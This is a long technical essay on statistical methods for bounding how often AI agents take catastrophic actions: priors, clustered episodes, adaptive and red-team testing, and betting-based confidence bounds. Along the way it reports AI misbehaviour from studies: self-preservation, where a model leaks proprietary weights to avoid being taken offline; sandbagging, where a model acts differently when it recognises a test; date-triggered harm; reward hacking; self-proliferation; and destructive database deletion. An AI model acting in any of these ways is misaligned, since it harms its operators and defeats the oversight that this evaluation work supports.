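Testers can learn more from each trial by looking for failures instead of waiting for them. Kaur treats a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial, with probability q₁ of eliciting harm from an unsafe model and q₀ of eliciting it from an acceptable one. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

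In her illustration, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model (q₁) and a 10% chance against a safe one (q₀). One campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with clean prompts would take about 4,400 of them at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. If q₀ is 85%, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, and five of them are weaker evidence than one failed campaign with q₀ at 10%. If q₀ is also 90%, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged, because the attack works equally well on safe and unsafe models. The attack success rate that red teams usually report corresponds to q₁, which is 90% in all three cases, so it doesn't show how much a failed campaign proves.

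To use this, testers need a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, on which to measure q₁. They also need at least an upper limit on q₀. The control is the weak point for rare catastrophic actions, because a model trained to misbehave may be much easier to provoke than one that misbehaves once in a million episodes. A model may also hold back if it recognizes the campaign as a test. If an expert sends a hundred probes and chooses each in light of the last answer, they count as one trial. Even a campaign that distinguishes the two kinds of model very well only helps testers decide which kind they have, and doesn't give a rate for the target population.

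### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statisticians describe their uncertainty about the failure rate p with a probability distribution, the prior, and update it with the data to get the posterior. The usual prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1). After n episodes with k failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior, so a and b act like counts of failures and successes already seen. If k = 0, the chance that the next episode fails is a/(a + b + n).

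With a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) used this uniform prior for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To be 99% sure that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, an assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure, one fewer than the classical method requires. With one failure, the total rises to 6,635. If the software fails on its 1,000th demand, it must pass another 5,635 after the repair, which is more than the 4,602 needed in a fresh run. This assumes that the repair introduces no new fault.

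The close match with the classical answer makes the uniform prior look neutral, but it is a rather pessimistic belief. It implies that an agent with n clean episodes has about an even chance of getting through n more. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the same 50:50 result for software that runs continuously. Other priors give very different answers after 10,000 clean episodes:

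| Belief before testing | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a catastrophe in the next million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 3,300 | 99% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), another common default | 1 in 5,200 | 90% |
| 50% that the agent never fails, 50% uniform | 0 | 0.01% |
| 50% that the agent never fails, 50% that it fails once in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 47.5% |

The last two rows both start with even odds that the agent is perfect. In the third row, the alternative consists mostly of high failure rates, which 10,000 clean episodes rule out, leaving perfection as the more likely explanation. In the fourth, the alternative is a rate that the test could hardly detect, so the odds barely change. The first two priors would give almost the same estimate after a hundred observed failures, but they still disagree after none. A rate of exactly zero is also hard to defend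 for an agent that chooses its words partly at random.

There is no way to avoid choosing a prior. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a prior meant to express total ignorance, with its parameters a and b shrinking to zero, yields no usable posterior when there are no failures. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) discuss building the prior from the records of similar equipment, which often gives more accurate results than a default prior. For an AI agent, those records would come from earlier models, which can be a poor guide because successive Claude models behaved very differently in Anthropic's simulated exercise.

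### Why testing alone runs out

Engineers faced the same problem when software began to fly aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies until one failed would take 114 years. The paper makes an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. For a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, the same test would take an average of 1.3 years.

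They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In data from six programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions independently fail on one input in a million each, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

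A recent method for agents uses a similar multiplication. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) reanalyzes a test of self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to spread and sustain itself. Testers placed two Gemini models at the start of each of four steps, ten times per step, and neither model ever completed a step. If a full success requires all four steps in a row, the four small probabilities multiply, and forty short runs put the chance of success in one full attempt below about 1 in 16,600, with 97.5% confidence. Reaching the same bound by testing the full task directly would take about 61,000 runs without a success.

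To keep the agent's overall chance of success below 1%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can allow 185 tries at individual steps if every setback sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Multiplying the steps' success probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the steps share a hidden cause, such as a trick that solves all four, and the test can't rule that out.

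### What evidence about design can add

A strong prior could in principle make up for limited testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how strong it would have to be. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after a thousand hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

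A developer's track record supports only modest priors. If ten earlier products all met their target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh will too is 11/12, or 92%. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They write that cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible but shifted the doubt to whether the software that checks the results is right. For agents, that is the problem of detector sensitivity. They also suggest treating good design practice as evidence that a system has no faults at all, the kind of belief in the third row of the table of priors. That belief is more plausible for a small, simple program than for a language model.

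Design evidence may therefore help most with the software around the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, so that nobody has to prove that the complex part is extremely reliable. If testing shows that an agent attempts a catastrophic action in at most 1 in 10,000 episodes, a guard that blocks 99.9% of those attempts would reduce the rate of harm to at most 1 in 10 million. But the guard must block 99.9% of the attempts this particular agent makes, and confirming that takes 2,995 of them, all blocked. At one attempt per 10,000 episodes, collecting that many would take about 30 million episodes, the same number as testing the agent and guard together from the start.

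Engineers can avoid this burden if they can verify the guard by inspection, for example by confirming that the agent's account has no permission to delete the database. Littlewood and Strigini caution that such proofs apply to a description of the system, which may not match the system itself. Anthropic's test environments, for instance, were supposed to have no internet access.

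## Correcting for episodes that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that the n episodes are independent, but episodes of one agent often have so much in common that they provide far less evidence than n independent episodes would.

### What episodes share

The steps of a trajectory depend on one another because each step's input includes the agent's earlier outputs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that errors at different steps were correlated in real traces from four models. Counting episodes instead of steps avoids treating these correlated steps as independent.

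Separate episodes can share a task, including its wording and traps, and episodes on different tasks can share a server or an outside service. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists delays, rate limits and retry rules among the reasons an agent's runs differ. If one of these affects a whole batch at once, it makes the runs in that batch alike. An agent with memory can carry a mistaken belief from one episode into the next. Agents that work together read one another's messages, so a team's work on a task is best counted as one episode.

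Testers can remove some of this dependence by resetting the environment between runs. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses mock email, calendar and document services whose databases can be restored to a saved state, so that changes made in one run don't carry over to the next. Runs of the same task are still not fully independent, because they contain the same traps.

All the episodes also run on the same model weights. This is not a problem if the stated rate is about that model, unless one feature of the weights governs the model's behavior in every test. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that policy limits how much the tests can reveal, however many are run.

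### The design effect

Statisticians call a group of related episodes a cluster. Suppose testers draw k clusters at random and run m episodes in each, so that n = km. If cluster i has failure rate pᵢ and the average rate is p, the intraclass correlation is

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)].

It is 0 if every cluster has the same rate, and 1 if each cluster either always fails or never does. The variance of the observed failure rate is then

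[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent episodes. The second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The design effect grows with m because each episode partly repeats the information in the other m − 1 episodes in its group. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which can't exceed k/ρ however large m becomes.

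Three studies show how large the correction can be. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines when chatbots name individual people. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and web search.

| Data | Runs per cluster | ρ | Total runs | Effective sample size |
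|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers, clustered by prompt | 20 | 0.258 | 2,400 | 407 |
| Programming problems, median model | 5 | 0.744 | 495 | 124 |
| The 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o | 64 | 0.304 | 1,664 | 83 |

These correlations describe ordinary outcomes, such as right and wrong answers. The value for catastrophic actions may be much smaller or much larger.

Published safety results rarely include enough information to make this correction. Kaur describes a test in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do so. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur examined nine public documents about frontier models and found none that reported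 how the trials depended on one another.

### A clean record from ten environments

Suppose 5% of the environments an agent will work in are faulty, for example because a backup folder looks like a temporary one. The agent destroys data in 1% of episodes in faulty environments and never does in the others, so the true rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁴. Testers draw 10 environments, run 1,000 episodes in each, and see no failures. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the true rate.

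This mistake is likely because the chance of drawing no faulty environment is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A rule that should be wrong in at most 5% of campaigns is therefore wrong in about 60% of them. If the 10,000 episodes had been independent, the chance of a clean record would have been 0.7%.

The testers can instead count environments. Running 1,000 episodes in a faulty environment would almost certainly expose the fault, so they have in effect checked ten environments and found none faulty. If a share f of all environments is faulty, the chance of that result is (1 − f)^10. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound of about 26% on f.

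If the testers know that faulty environments fail 1% of the time, the overall failure rate is at most 0.26%. If they don't know that rate, they must allow for environments that fail every time, and the bound on the overall rate is also 26%. An environment with failure rate pᵢ has no failures in m runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m, which is never more than 1 − pᵢ. If the overall failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in k independently drawn environments is therefore at most (1 − p)^k. The resulting bound on p, about 3/k when k is large, holds however strongly the episodes within an environment depend on one another.

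A bound based on the effective sample size needs a value for ρ. Here ρ is only 0.0095, but with 1,000 runs per environment the design effect is 10.5. That leaves 953 effective episodes and gives a bound of 0.31%, close to the 0.26% above. But Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only an approximation, and she recommends methods such as the beta-binomial model, in which the clusters' failure rates follow a Beta distribution.

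But the beta-binomial model can also mislead. Even with the correct average rate and ρ, the model gives a 29% chance of a clean record in this example, when the true chance is 60%. If 20% of environments were faulty, the true rate would be 0.2% and the record would be clean 11% of the time. After a clean record, the model's 95% bound would be about 0.1%, so it would fall below the true rate more than twice as often as the intended 5%. The chance of a clean record depends on how failure rates are spread across environments, which ρ only partly captures.

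### Dependence along a sequence

Episodes that carry memory forward form a sequence instead of separate clusters. If ρⱼ is the correlation between outcomes j episodes apart, the effective sample size of a long sequence is n/τ, where

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

is the autocorrelation time. If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor r with each episode, τ = (1 + r)/(1 − r). For r = 0.9, τ is 19, and 10,000 episodes are worth about 526.

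Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model of this kind for safety software. Let x be the overall failure rate and λ the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − x)[1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n − 1),

which is close to e^(−n(1 − λ)x) when x is small and n is large. At λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and 10,000 clean tests count as 1,000 independent ones. The autocorrelation formula gives about half as many because it measures the precision of an average, which also suffers from the varying length of the bursts. A clean record depends only on whether any burst occurred.

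At λ = 1 the formula reduces to 1 − x for any n, so further clean tests provide no evidence. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who can't rule this out and wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a target once set for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. One of their example priors, Beta(1, 10,000), gives the assessor 63% confidence before any tests. If the assessor assumes independence, confidence reaches 96% after 22,000 clean tests and nearly 100% after a million. If the assessor instead allows a 5% chance that outcomes are positively correlated, and takes the worst case consistent with that doubt, Salako and Zhao's formula shows confidence peaking at about 83% after 22,000 clean tests and falling to about 17% after a million.

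Confidence falls because, if failures are independent, a million clean tests are unlikely at nearly every failure rate the prior allows, even rates that meet the target, whereas they are expected if the tests could never have revealed a failure. This result assumes a prior that gives no weight to a failure rate of exactly zero, and Salako and Zhao report preliminary signs that it largely disappears otherwise. A very long clean record is still worth investigating. Salako and Zhao suggest that it could come from unusually easy tests or a checker that misses failures.

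### What to resample

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval from dependent data. The analyst draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement, recalculates the failure rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the interval from the spread of results. Each draw should take a unit that the testers sampled independently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that drawing correlated rows one by one understates the variance, just as treating them as independent does. For 670 responses to 52 prompts, that study no longer had the individual judgments, so it calculated the interval using a sample size of 52.

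Data often have several levels, and the analyst has to choose which one to resample. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) has 27,000 trials nested in 4,425 runs, 704 videos and 352 actors, and resamples videos because trials from one video share footage, lighting and an actor. For agents with memory, *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples tasks because attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. If memory also carries over from task to task, the analyst can split the sequence of tasks into blocks much longer than the span of the memory's influence and resample whole blocks.

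The method needs a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 for a related family of cluster-based standard errors, which are too small with fewer clusters. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports narrow intervals from a bootstrap over only five datasets, but warns against taking them as evidence of a large effective sample.

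When no failures have been observed, the bootstrap gives no information, because every resampled dataset consists entirely of zeros and the interval runs from zero to zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which was three times the ordinary standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage. This method has the same problem. It adds up products of deviations from the mean within each cluster, so the standard error is zero when every outcome is identical. The estimate of ρ is then undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

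The bootstrap can still understate the upper bound when only one environment shows failures. If that environment is one of ten, 35% of the bootstrap datasets omit it. The 95% upper bound on the share of environments with failures is 30% by the bootstrap and 39% by the exact binomial method. Testers could estimate ρ from precursors, which are more common, but they would have to assume that catastrophes cluster in the same way. Counting the environments without failures doesn't require this assumption.

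### How intervals widen in a study of harmful actions

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 94 conflicts in which it could keep to its goal only by doing harm. In one, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending proprietary model weights to an outsider. Each conflict was run in three versions of a simulated mailbox. In the explicit version, the prompt contained the relevant messages and named the harmful action as the only way to protect the goal. The second version left out that statement, and in the third the model also had to find and open the messages itself.

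Jaipersaud and Creager collected 20 trajectories per conflict in each version, or 1,880 per version. The model took the harmful action in 45.3% of them in the explicit version, 25.4% in the second and 2.8% in the third. They split each rate into the share of trajectories that ended in either harm or refusal (the resolved ones) and the harmful share of those. They then calculated two sets of 95% intervals for the changes between versions:

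| Change between versions | Fall, in percentage points | Interval for these 94 conflicts | Interval when goals and harms also vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit to second, resolved share | 18.3 | 14.7 to 19.6 | 5.6 to 32.0 |
| Explicit to second, harmful share | 15.6 | 11.4 to 17.7 | −5.7 to 41.7 |
| Second to third, resolved share | 42.7 | 40.0 to 44.6 | 26.4 to 59.6 |
| Second to third, harmful share | 25.8 | 18.3 to 27.6 | −0.9 to 50.7 |

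The first set of intervals holds the conflicts fixed, so it reflects only the randomness of repeated runs. The second set also resamples the goals and harms from which Jaipersaud and Creager built the conflicts, and its intervals are five to eight times as wide. Resampling the 94 conflicts independently would not have been enough, because conflicts that share a goal or a harm can resemble one another. Two of the wider intervals include zero. Jaipersaud and Creager conclude that the fall in the harmful share holds for these conflicts but not necessarily for other goals and harms. In the third version, that share is also based on fewer conflicts, because 25 of the 94 produced neither harm nor refusal.

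Both sets of intervals are valid, but the first is for someone who will deploy an agent on exactly the tested tasks, and the second is for claims about a wider target population. Pooling all runs as if they were independent is appropriate for neither purpose. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

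### Blocks and more varied environments

When testers compare two agents in the same environments, each environment forms a block, and differences between environments largely cancel out. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered every prompt, so widening the intervals for comparisons between models by the design effect would have adjusted them in the wrong direction. Miller calculates that, for two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question can cut the variance of the difference by a third.

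Blocks can also help to locate a fault. If testers run every task in every environment, they can see whether failures cluster in one environment or on one task, which suggests where the fault lies. But using blocks does not replace testing in more environments when the goal is to bound a single agent's failure rate.

Those environments must be able to differ in whatever causes the failures. A thousand copies of one server image may count as one environment. Similarly, more runs in settings built by a single company, like those behind Anthropic's four incidents, provide little evidence about settings built by others. If testers deliberately choose varied environments, they also need to weight the results to match the target population.

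### More environments or more runs in each

Zhou and colleagues write the variance of a score from N problems with R runs each as

(σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N,

where σ_b² is the variance between problems and μ_w the average variance between runs of one problem. More runs reduce only the second term, while more problems reduce both. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a budget of 400 runs when differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as differences between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

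Running the same problem repeatedly often adds little precision. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, all five runs of a problem agreed about 80% of the time, and even unlimited runs per problem would have narrowed the median model's interval by at most 14%.

The faulty-environment example shows what this means for a clean record. Each row uses 10,000 episodes, and the true rate is 0.05%:

| Environments | Episodes in each | Chance of a clean record | Bound if faulty environments are known to fail 1% of the time | Bound with no such knowledge |
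|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.26% | 26% |
| 100 | 100 | 4% | 0.047% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8% | 0.031% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.030% | 0.030% |

With one episode per environment, the episodes are independent and the ordinary rule of three is correct.

Environments cost money to build, however. If a new one costs c_p and a run costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues find that the variance is lowest at

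R* = √[(μ_w/σ_b²)(c_p/c_g)]

runs per problem. For their programming problems, repetition starts to pay once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. In the faulty-environment example, where ρ is small, the ratio μ_w/σ_b² is about 104. If an environment costs as much as 100 episodes, R* is about 102. For the price of 10 environments with 1,000 episodes each, testers could run 102 episodes in each of 54 environments, which would cut the chance of a misleading clean record from 60% to 17%.

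Testers also need to repeat some runs to learn how much they vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single run of a task can't show whether other runs would end the same way, and sets aside part of the budget for repeats, chosen before seeing any results. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs per problem are enough to estimate the variances. But a pilot with no catastrophes can't measure these variances for catastrophic actions, so it can't supply R*. Testers who don't want to guess can use the bound in the table's last column, which depends only on the number of environments. Extra runs in the same environments may uncover a failure, but they don't lower that bound.

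## Bounds that survive adaptive and adversarial testing

The corrections for shared tasks and environments assume that testers fix their plan before seeing any results, but most testers choose each new task based on what the agent has done so far and stop when they think they have seen enough. Statisticians can allow for this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. If the agent takes no catastrophic action in n episodes, the bound is still 3/n, but it applies only to the episodes the testers ran.

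### How looking at results breaks an interval

The guarantee of an ordinary 95% bound holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance. Suppose an agent fails in exactly 1% of episodes, and a team keeps testing until the exact binomial upper bound drops below 1%. The team can stop after 299 episodes if none have failed, which happens 5% of the time. Otherwise it can keep testing and stop at 473 episodes with one failure, 628 with two, or 773 with three. By episode 773, there is an 11% chance that the team has wrongly concluded that the failure rate is below 1%, and this chance approaches 100% if the team is willing to test indefinitely.

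Warnings against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data date back to the 1940s, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). The paper also cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing this.

Choosing tasks based on earlier results causes a separate error. If testers drop a type of task after it produces a failure, the rest of their results make the agent look too safe, and if they keep returning to it, their results make the agent look too dangerous. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a language model's error rate from a small part of a benchmark. When it favored informative questions, the plain average of the results was off by about one percentage point on two benchmarks and two points on a third, and collecting more answers did not remove the error.

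### Evidence as winnings from a fair bet

A bettor starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "this agent fails in at least 1% of episodes". Before each episode, the bettor uses anything seen so far to choose a stake, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The bettor can't borrow, so wealth never falls below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor's wealth is a supermartingale under any strategy, which means its expected next value never exceeds its current value. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

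Ville's inequality quantifies the strength of that evidence. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never goes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, if the bettor quits on reaching $20, expected wealth is still at most $1. The chance of reaching $20 can therefore be at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push expected wealth above $1. The bound holds over the whole sequence of bets, so testers can check the wealth after each episode and stop whenever they like.

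An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the measure's expected value is at most 1 no matter when testers stop. The bettor's wealth is the standard example. To get an interval, testers run a separate bet against every possible failure rate and keep the rates whose bettors have not reached $20. The result is a series of intervals called a confidence sequence. In at least 95% of campaigns, every interval in the series contains the true rate.

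*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that Ville's inequality doesn't by itself permit testers to change the experiment as they go. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) distinguishes e-processes that assume a fixed source of data from those that remain valid when the source changes in response to earlier results. Testers who pick tasks adaptively need the second kind, in which each bet is fair given the full history.

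### The bet behind a clean record

Let pₜ be the conditional hazard of episode t, given everything that happened before it, including the testers' choice of task. Nobody has to know these numbers. Set M₀ = 1 and define

Mₙ = exp(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) if the first n episodes contain no catastrophe, and Mₙ = 0 otherwise.

This is the wealth of a bettor who stakes everything on each episode being clean. Episode n is clean with probability 1 − pₙ, in which case the wealth grows by a factor of exp(pₙ). Otherwise the bettor is ruined. The expected wealth after episode n, given the history, is therefore

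Mₙ₋₁ × (1 − pₙ) × exp(pₙ) ≤ Mₙ₋₁,

because 1 − p is never more than exp(−p). So Mₙ is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it reaches 20 in at most 5% of campaigns. In the other 95%, as long as the record is clean,

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ < ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

Dividing by n gives an average hazard below 3/n. This is the rule of three again, but without the requirement that episodes be independent. It holds even if the episodes share a server, the agent carries memories from one to the next, and the testers choose tasks and stop as they please. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) uses a related quantity, a "cumulative hazard clock", to limit false alarms in monitoring systems.

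This freedom does not weaken the bound, because a record that is clean after 1,000 episodes was also clean at every earlier point. Looking early therefore gives testers no extra chance of a lucky result. The extra chances in the 1% example all came from continuing after a failure.

### Carrying on after a failure

Once a catastrophe occurs, Mₙ is zero for good and gives no bound. Testers who want a bound that tolerates failures have to stake less. Suppose each failure multiplies the bettor's wealth by about e^(−θ) instead of zero, for some θ fixed in advance. The same argument then shows that, after K failures,

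p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ < (ln 20 + θK)/(1 − e^(−θ))

at every n at once, in at least 95% of campaigns. Dividing the right-hand side by n bounds the average hazard:

| Failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent episodes, number fixed in advance | 3.00 | 4.74 | 6.30 | 7.75 | 11.84 |
| Adaptive, everything staked | 3.00 | no bound | no bound | no bound | no bound |
| Adaptive, θ = 2 | 3.46 | 5.78 | 8.09 | 10.40 | 17.34 |
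| Adaptive, θ = 1 | 4.74 | 6.32 | 7.90 | 9.49 | 14.23 |

A team should stake nearly everything if it expects a clean record and choose a smaller θ if it expects a few failures. Choosing θ after seeing the results would bring back the original problem. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly warn that their own rule for clean records needs recalibrating if testers may also use it after the agent succeeds.

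Teams often patch an agent after a failure and restart the test. A team can keep the guarantee by splitting the 5% error allowance among versions, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each later one. To report a rate below 1%, the first version needs 369 clean episodes, the second 439, the third 508 and the tenth 993. The chance of any false report is at most 5%, however many versions the team tries.

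### What the bound leaves open

The bound covers the average risk across the episodes that testers ran, so some episodes can be much riskier than the bound. Suppose 9,900 episodes carry no risk and the last 100 carry a 2% risk each. The average risk is 2 in 10,000, and testers would see no catastrophe 13% of the time. In that case the bound of 3 in 10,000 would be correct, but another episode like the last 100 would still have a 2% chance of catastrophe. Testers could also halve the bound by adding 10,000 trivial tasks, without making the agent any safer on the others. A reader therefore needs to know which tasks make up n.

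New environments raise the same difficulty. In the faulty-environment example, the hazard in a clean campaign averages about 5 in 100,000, because environments that have already run for hundreds of episodes without incident are probably sound. But the first episode in a new environment is ten times as risky.

The bound also applies only to the test, not to deployment. An agent that does harm only after a certain date has zero hazard throughout a test that ends before it, so a correct bound from that test wouldn't limit the harm the agent does later. Extending the bound to deployment requires what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. In their setting, the success probabilities measured in the test must be upper limits on those in deployment after every possible history, and an upper limit on the average is not enough. They state that their test doesn't check this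 assumption.

### Drawing tasks with known probabilities

Testers can draw conclusions about the target population of tasks if they know how the tasks they chose relate to it. The simplest way is to draw each task at random from that population and reset the agent before each episode. Before its task is drawn, every episode then has the same probability p of a catastrophic action, which is the average rate across the population. If none of n episodes contains a catastrophic action, testers can conclude with about 95% confidence that p < 3/n.

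Now suppose testers prefer some tasks to others. They draw task x with probability Q(x), although its share of the target population is P(x), and they may change Q after every result. If P(x)/Q(x) is never more than some number B, every task comes up at least 1/B as often as it would in real use. Before each draw, the hazard is therefore at least p/B. Since the hazards in a clean record sum to less than 3,

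p < 3B/n.

In effect, the testers have n/B episodes instead of n. Suppose file editing makes up 20% of real use, but testers find it dull and choose it only 0.2% of the time, so B is 100. After 10,000 clean episodes, the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The looser bound is justified because they have run only about 20 file-editing episodes, which can't rule out a 14% failure rate on that fifth of real use. If they never choose file editing, B is infinite and there is no bound.

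Li and colleagues describe an easy safeguard, which is to draw from the target population with probability 1/B and follow any policy the rest of the time. A team that draws half its episodes from the target population has B = 2 and a bound of 6/n, and it can use the other half to test tasks where it suspects failures. When failures do occur, they multiply each one by P(x)/Q(x), so a failure with a weight of 100 counts as 100 failures. They also cap the bettor's stake at 1/B, because a larger stake could lose more than the bettor has.

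That cap can make adaptive sampling less efficient than uniform sampling. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and uses the records of earlier models to choose what to ask next. If its sampling rule gives one question a tenth of its share under uniform sampling, the largest permitted bet shrinks by a factor of between 5.5 and 10. In one experiment, the paper's betting method needed far more questions with this rule than with uniform sampling, even though the rule used the true probability of a correct answer to every question. *CELEUS* limits this problem by giving each remaining question at least 40% of its uniform share, so no weight exceeds 2.5.

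Reweighting by itself never gives a tighter bound than a clean record of the same length from the target population, because B can't be less than 1. It helps only if testers know where catastrophes can't happen. Suppose an agent lacks the permissions to do serious damage on 99% of its tasks. Testers can limit sampling to the other 1%, keeping those tasks in their natural proportions, and n clean episodes then bound the overall rate at 0.03/n. This hundredfold gain depends entirely on the permissions working as the testers believe.

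Weights also correct only for the choice of tasks, not for differences between the test environment and the real one. OpenAI ran into this problem when it had a new model write the next response to the openings of real ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a predicted rate of 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, while the real rate was 35.2. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing the task as intended. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and little of it came from changes in what users asked.

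### When an adversary picks the tasks

A red team that follows its instincts can't say what Q was, so it can't reweight. It can still bound the average hazard of the tasks it chose. Let g be the ratio of that average hazard to the average rate p in the target population. A clean record then gives

p < 3/(gn).

If the red team's tasks are at least as dangerous as real ones (g ≥ 1), the ordinary bound of 3/n is conservative. If they are only a tenth as dangerous (g = 0.1), the correct bound is 30/n.

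The value of g can be below 1 even though red teams are trying to cause failures, because an agent may recognize a hostile request and refuse it. For example, it may almost always refuse a blunt instruction to destroy a customer database, yet delete the same database when an administrator asks it to free up disk space. Anthropic's four incidents arose from network settings that nobody had designed as an attack.

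The target population may also include attackers who are better than the red team. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out that the failure rate in adversarial testing depends on the attacker's knowledge, abilities, strategy and budget. It recommends treating red-team results as evidence about the particular search the testers ran.

To look for evidence about g, testers can run the red team's tasks alongside randomly drawn real ones and compare how often precursors occur. If precursors are 50 times as common in the red team's tasks, g is probably above 1, unless catastrophes arise in a way that doesn't involve those precursors. Testers can also plant faults that ordinary use would sometimes trigger, and see whether the red team triggers them at least as often. If an earlier model is already in use, they can compare its failure rate in the red team's tests with its rate in deployment.

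Failures in ordinary use can refute the premise that g is at least 1. Suppose a red team runs 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe. If the premise holds, this implies a rate below 3 in 10,000 in ordinary use. Two catastrophes in the agent's first 500 ordinary episodes would then be strong evidence against that bound, because the chance of two or more would be at most about 1%. A single catastrophe would be weaker evidence, because the chance of at least one could be as high as 14%.

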